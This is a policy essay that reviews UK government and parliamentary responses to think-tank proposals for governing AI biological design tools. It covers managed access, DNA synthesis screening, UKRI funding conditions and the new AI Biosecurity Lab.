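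The release of AlphaFold 3 in 2024 illustrates the last point. Google DeepMind at first offered the model only through a web server, which limited users to ten submissions a day and a fixed set of small molecules. In an open letter to *Nature*, which had published the results, scientists protested that even the peer reviewers had been unable to see the code. DeepMind then released the code for running the model and offered the weights on request for non-commercial research. This was a form of tiered access, but DeepMind adopted it only after researchers had pushed for openness. Restrictions can also lead other scientists to spend time rebuilding a tool, as the OpenFold team did with AlphaFold 2, and if they publish the copy, the restriction only delays access.

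Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated system to make the decisions. They also argue that hosting can widen access, since many biologists lack the computers or programming skill to run a downloaded model.

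*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes to save effort by relying on the vetting that research institutions already do when they hire, train and supervise scientists. Most designs have no practical use until someone tests them in a laboratory, so most legitimate users have an institution to vouch for them. This seems a sensible way to keep out lone amateurs, but it would do much less to stop state weapons programmes, which have their own institutions.

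Yassif, who leads NTI's biological programme, says NTI's next steps are to define the risk tiers more clearly and to work with partners on a platform that demonstrates managed access. Until someone runs such a platform, it will be hard to know how much the checks cost or how many legitimate users they deter.

### Voluntary guidelines

CLTR's third recommendation was that DSIT should write guidelines for the responsible development of BTs, to help stop developers releasing risky models without suitable precautions. DSIT would begin by asking developers for voluntary commitments while exploring other ways to encourage compliance. Moulange and colleagues give examples of what developers might promise: to evaluate a model before releasing it, to withhold the paper and weights until the evaluation is finished, and to monitor how people use the model after release.

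Smith and colleagues wanted to delay regulation until the risks and possible mitigations were better understood. They expected the risk assessments to help clarify the risks, and the safeguards research and guidelines to help clarify the mitigations. Another reason for caution is that many small academic groups in the field lack the money or expertise to comply with elaborate rules, so a badly aimed law could stop useful work that a large company could have continued. Moulange and colleagues also warn that developers could exploit differences between countries' rules.

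Some developers are willing to make voluntary commitments. In March 2024, protein design researchers published a statement of values with ten commitments, which 186 people had signed by April 2025. But the signatories are probably people who already take misuse seriously, and a pledge does not influence developers who have never heard of it. When the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, it initially needed only seven companies to agree, whereas BT developers are spread across dozens of countries and DSIT has little influence over most of them. Epoch's survey is also discouraging, because most of the models it covers came out after the statement, though it does not compare signatories with other developers.

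In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. A government could combine such triggers with CLTR's approach by starting with voluntary guidelines and announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to replace them with law.

Guidelines can also have some force without a law if funders and journals adopt them. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, sets out the safeguards it expects in such research, so scientists who want its grants have a reason to pay attention. Journals could apply similar pressure, but most journals and many funders currently require researchers to share their data and tools openly. An official guideline would at least give developers who want to withhold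 data or tools a respectable reason to do so. Small groups would also need help to follow it, which RAND's planned self-assessment calculator might provide.

CLTR's reason for waiting has partly weakened since 2024. The Global Risk Index has somewhat improved understanding of the risks, but the mitigations are not much better understood because so few developers have tried any. A legal duty to assess certain kinds of tool before release is therefore easier to justify than a duty to install a particular safeguard.

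### How other proposals go further

Moulange and colleagues published their proposals a few months before CLTR's March 2024 paper, which Moulange also helped to write. They list 25 measures, running from the collection of training data to the laboratory, and pick out seven as particularly promising:

- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities
- giving users a way to report vulnerabilities
- controlling access to models
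- checking who customers are
- screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA
- securing laboratory equipment
- building shared infrastructure for hosting models

Unlike CLTR's three recommendations, screening orders and securing equipment apply when someone tries to turn a design into something physical, so they can work even if the design came from an open tool with no safeguards.

The earlier paper's seven measures also differ from CLTR's later advice. They omit voluntary commitments and the filtering of inputs and outputs, which accounts for two of CLTR's three examples of safeguards. They include model evaluation, which CLTR soon afterwards advised against as a first step for BTs. This may be because CLTR was advising one government on what to do next, while the earlier paper listed options for developers and governments in general. Even so, people who knew each other's work well (Smith,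 Rose and Nelson had commented on the earlier paper) evidently had not agreed on which measures should come first.

NTI mainly adds practical detail. Its 2024 paper proposed pilot projects, including a trial of output screening at a company that designs proteins for clients. Such a company has a financial incentive to fill every order, so the trial would show how many false alarms a business could tolerate. The 2026 framework set out who should check what before granting access, which CLTR had left for researchers to work out.

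*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends adding public funding and legal requirements. The US government would run a secure platform where developers could host their tools, with checks on users and real-time monitoring. Hosts would need a procedure for handling suspicious activity, such as reviewing it, suspending the user or telling the authorities. Congress would require binding national standards for rating tools and controlling access, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Federal agencies would also set mandatory standards for releasing weights, and developers of the most advanced design tools would have to document a risk assessment before release. The report would combine these requirements with rewards such as tax credits, and use legal liability as a backstop.

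The hosting platform has support from both sides of the argument. It answers the objection that academics cannot afford managed access. Even Rivera, who opposes managed access for current tools, wants US national laboratories to build the capacity to host riskier ones, which may arrive soon. But some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought foreign scientists might find it hard to take part in a platform run by the US government, and one said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

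The binding standards are harder to defend at this stage. They would turn risk levels into legal categories, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established best practices exist for assigning those levels. A developer can dispute or ignore a voluntary rating, but a mistaken legal rating could hold up research until the rules changed. A government could pay for hosting without settling the ratings first, because hosting would make tools easier for biologists to use whatever risk the tools posed.

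## How Parliament and the UK government responded

A month after CLTR published its three requests, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee invited Sophie Rose to give evidence. The committee was looking into engineering biology, which means designing new or modified organisms and molecules and turning them into products. On 30 April 2024 it questioned her alongside Piers Millett, who runs the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science.

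Rose wanted the government to build enough expertise to assess what AI models could do and how dangerous each capability would be depending on who used it. She wanted officials to repeat these assessments periodically to see which capabilities were improving and where safeguards were needed. She thought the risks were too poorly understood to regulate yet, but might eventually justify regulation.

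This broadly matched CLTR's request for risk assessment, though Rose was answering a question about large language models and spoke of AISI doing some of the work. At the end, a peer asked both witnesses for their top three recommendations. Rose's first was risk assessment, and her others were better screening of synthetic DNA and a process for overseeing research that someone could misuse. She did not include CLTR's requests for safeguards research and developer guidelines, possibly only because biological tools were a small part of the inquiry's subject.

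Rose also asked the government to consider extending the customer checks that DNA manufacturers carry out to other parts of engineering biology, but she did not say which. Such checks would be a form of managed access if they were applied to BTs.

### Where a design becomes DNA

Millett told the peers that controlling intangible technologies would remain extremely difficult, and that governments have a much better chance of intervening when someone turns digital information back into biology. A person who has designed something harmful on a computer still has to make it, which usually means obtaining synthetic DNA or RNA, and synthesis screening is a check at that point.

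When an order arrives, the manufacturer compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, an expert has to work out what the customer is really ordering. The manufacturer also checks who the customer is, whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material, and whether they will use it in a suitably safe laboratory.

Rose explained that neither check had an agreed standard. Companies disagreed about which sequences should cause concern and what made a customer legitimate. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had promised to screen their orders, but no law required it. Some manufacturers had told CLTR they would welcome a legal requirement. Screening costs money, so without a requirement, a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. A requirement would also make it easier for companies to justify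 intrusive questions to their customers.

Screening can catch a design from any BT, but software that looks for known sequences can miss a redesigned one. Millett wanted research to make screening more resilient to AI. Screening also doesn't help if an attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen. Few companies make synthetic DNA in the UK, so Millett thought it might be more useful to require British researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen.

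### The committee's report and the government's position

The general election of July 2024 interrupted the inquiry, and the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee did not publish its report, *Don't fail to scale*, until 14 January 2025. The report quotes both witnesses at length and largely adopts their advice on screening. The committee wanted the UK to work towards making screening mandatory for anyone who makes or orders synthetic DNA in the country. Including buyers matters because the UK relies heavily on manufacturers in the United States and China.

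The committee made no recommendations on biological tools. Its biosecurity chapter includes Millett's warning that AI was making it quicker and cheaper to make things with biology, for good or harm, but the chapter's recommendations concern disease surveillance, screening, laboratory accidents and biodiversity. The chapter does not include Rose's case for periodic assessment of AI capabilities.

The government replied to the committee on 17 March 2025. A month later it set out its position on AI and biology in *Governance of Engineering Biology* (2025), a response to the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises ministers on regulating new technology. The council had recommended governing engineering biology products according to their properties, not the technology used to make them. Applied strictly, that principle would let a regulator examine a protein but not the tool that designed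 it. The government accepted the recommendation only in part, because it thought the combination of AI and biology might create risks broad enough to require governance of the underlying technology. This position allowed for rules on BTs, but the response did not propose any.

In Parliament, questions about biological tools have tended to become questions about synthetic DNA. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Lords exchange from July 2026 in which a peer warned that models like Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, could produce artificial pathogens, and asked whether it was time for mandatory regulation of synthetic DNA. The minister stressed the technology's benefits, acknowledged its risks, and said the government was looking at nucleic acid synthesis. Nobody in the exchange proposed assessing Evo 2 or setting terms for releasing models like it.

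### Risk assessment

The government has done much more to assess frontier models than to assess BTs. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) reported that the UK now had a permanent capability for testing whether "advanced AI" could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It also reported that the government had worked with companies to address the risks and help them develop their own thresholds. "Advanced AI" could include BTs, but the work on thresholds seems to have been with frontier developers.

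In its next annual report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the UK Government lists AISI's *Frontier Trends Report* of December 2025 among the year's achievements and promises a second edition that will further assess what frontier models can do in biology. The report does not list a regular review of specialised tools. The closest thing to one, the Global Risk Index, came from outside government. Officials may have reviewed these tools privately. The government notes that it cannot disclose some of its biosecurity work for national security reasons, and Halstead had advised governments to keep the results of such reviews private.

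The government already has some of the necessary expertise because public bodies use these tools. The UK Health Security Agency has used AI-enabled biological tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict whether strains of bird flu might jump to humans. One of the index's eight categories covers predicting how pathogens interact with their hosts, so the agency should be well placed to help DSIT judge how well such tools work.

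### Safeguards research

CLTR's request for research into technical safeguards has produced the fewest visible results. The 2026 report includes £115 million to strengthen the UK's defences against threats from AI, part of it for using AI to improve biosecurity and part for reducing the risks from autonomous agents, but it names no programme to develop safeguards for BTs.

CLTR had asked UKRI to invest in this research. UKRI's June 2026 policy instead sets conditions for research that UKRI funds for other reasons. The policy could still lead some grant holders to develop safeguards for their own tools.

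### Guidelines for developers

The same UKRI policy comes closest to the guidelines CLTR wanted. Its examples of research with potential misuse risk include the use of AI in work on pathogens or toxins. They also include "unrestricted access" to computational technologies that may enable such research, so UKRI treats how a developer releases a tool as part of the risk.

For example, a university group applying for a grant to build a model that predicts how mutations change a virus must identify how someone could misuse the work, consider safer ways of answering the same question, and assess the risks before it starts. If the risks increase during the project, the group must tell UKRI. Declaring a risk does not count against the application, which should encourage honesty, but UKRI can require a formal risk assessment or attach special conditions to the award.

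These requirements are stronger than a voluntary pledge, but they apply only to work that UKRI funds, so they do not cover a company using its own money or a foreign university with no UKRI grant. The policy also gives developers no detailed advice on when to withhold a model's weights or how to check its users. UKRI still expects researchers to follow its open research policies once they have dealt with the security concerns.

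CLTR had asked DSIT to write guidelines for BT developers and to seek voluntary commitments from them. The government's 2026 list of achievements includes neither. Ministers had shown some reluctance about commitments in April 2025, when they rejected the Regulatory Horizons Council's proposal to encourage companies to commit formally to responsible innovation. They said voluntary guidance could sometimes be the best way to avoid burdening innovators. The council's proposal covered companies in every sector, so rejecting it did not rule out CLTR's narrower one. The ministers' preference for voluntary guidance is also compatible with CLTR's advice, but DSIT would still have to write the guidelines.

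### From voluntary guidance to possible legislation

In October 2024 DSIT published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA and their customers, which includes keeping records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years. Officials have since surveyed how widely people are following it. In July 2026 the government said it would decide within the next year whether to give the guidance a legal basis. Screening has progressed further than any of CLTR's three requests for BTs, which did not include it.

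Policy on the tools themselves has been slower. In July 2025 the government said it hoped to develop "proportionate policy solutions" over the following year for the risks of biological data and of combining engineering biology with emerging technologies such as AI. When it reported back in July 2026, it mentioned sensitive data and DNA screening in its summary of that commitment but left out emerging technologies. The main new product was guidance for organisations that hold large amounts of British genomic data.

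In the same report, the government made a potentially much bigger promise, to scope options for legislation, including measures to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". Such a law would go beyond CLTR's 2024 advice to wait. The wording is broad enough to cover both BTs and frontier models that can do the same work, which would avoid the problem of defining a BT by how its developer made it. But scoping options is a very early step, and the government promised to act only when parliamentary time allowed. Keir Starmer's government, which made the promise, left office later in 2026.

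### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit that uses frontier AI to help the UK understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them.

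OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits and model access to the lab rather than cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through a biodefence programme. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The lab cannot use credits to pay biologists or buy sequencing machines, and the credits are worth their face value only if the lab needs that much computing.

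The lab will start by trying to detect emerging threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. Both would be useful whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. Rose had told the Lords committee that once an outbreak begins, the response is much the same whatever its origin. A faster vaccine would limit the damage from an attack that used an AI-designed pathogen, even if nobody found out which tool the attacker had used.

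But these priorities do not include overseeing BTs, such as by reviewing which tools are dangerous, developing safeguards for them, or advising their makers on release. The lab's wider mission includes understanding and preventing threats, so it could take on some of this work later. It may also become good at using BTs, since Basecamp Research, a British company, will give it access to biological AI models, and Google DeepMind hopes to offer specialised science models. That experience would help with risk assessment, though it would be awkward for the lab to judge the products of companies it relies on for models.

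The lab was part of a package worth about £600 million. 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, lists £65 million for developing countermeasures and £120 million in extra funding for AISI, which it describes as a body that regularly evaluates frontier models. In its 2024 paper, CLTR had asked AISI to include BTs in its safety research. AISI could spend some of the new money on this, but the reported purpose of the funding does not commit it to doing so.

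### How much influence CLTR had

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had access to the people making these decisions. In its account of its work from March to May 2024, it said that much of its current work consisted of workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government. It listed continuing advice to policy teams across DSIT, a roundtable with the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, and six commentaries on the Cabinet Office's draft assessments of long-term risks. These are CLTR's own descriptions, and they do not show what officials changed as a result.

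In February 2026, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said in a written answer that DSIT regularly engages CLTR, including through CLTR's membership of the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics*, 2026). The government set up the panel in September 2023 as the Biosecurity Leadership Council and renamed it in January 2025. Its members are experts from industry, universities and think tanks, who meet every quarter and help DSIT set priorities, including DNA screening and the combination of AI with engineering biology.

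The screening guidance is the most plausible example of CLTR's influence. CLTR published a paper on screening in November 2023. Rose and Millett were both on the council when they gave evidence in April 2024, and Millett told the peers that the council had been advising on screening. DSIT published its guidance that October, and the government later said that DSIT had done so on the council's recommendation. But CLTR was one of many influences. The government's 2023 biosecurity strategy had already promised to re-examine the issue, and the White House had published its own screening framework the day before Rose and Millett appeared. The guidance might well have come out without CLTR, perhaps later or in a different form.

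Asked what the government thought of a CLTR study of the costs and benefits of screening, Vallance said that CLTR had presented the study to DSIT and the panel, and that DSIT was monitoring how people used the voluntary guidance. He did not say whether the department accepted the study's findings.

It is harder still to credit CLTR with the government's work on AI. AISI was evaluating frontier models before CLTR published its requests, and CLTR wrote those requests with AISI and DSIT in mind. Advice fitted to what officials are already doing will almost inevitably resemble later policy in some ways. There would be stronger evidence of CLTR's influence if the government had adopted a proposal that few others were making. The closest to such a proposal is a regular, literature-based review of BTs, which the government has not publicly announced.
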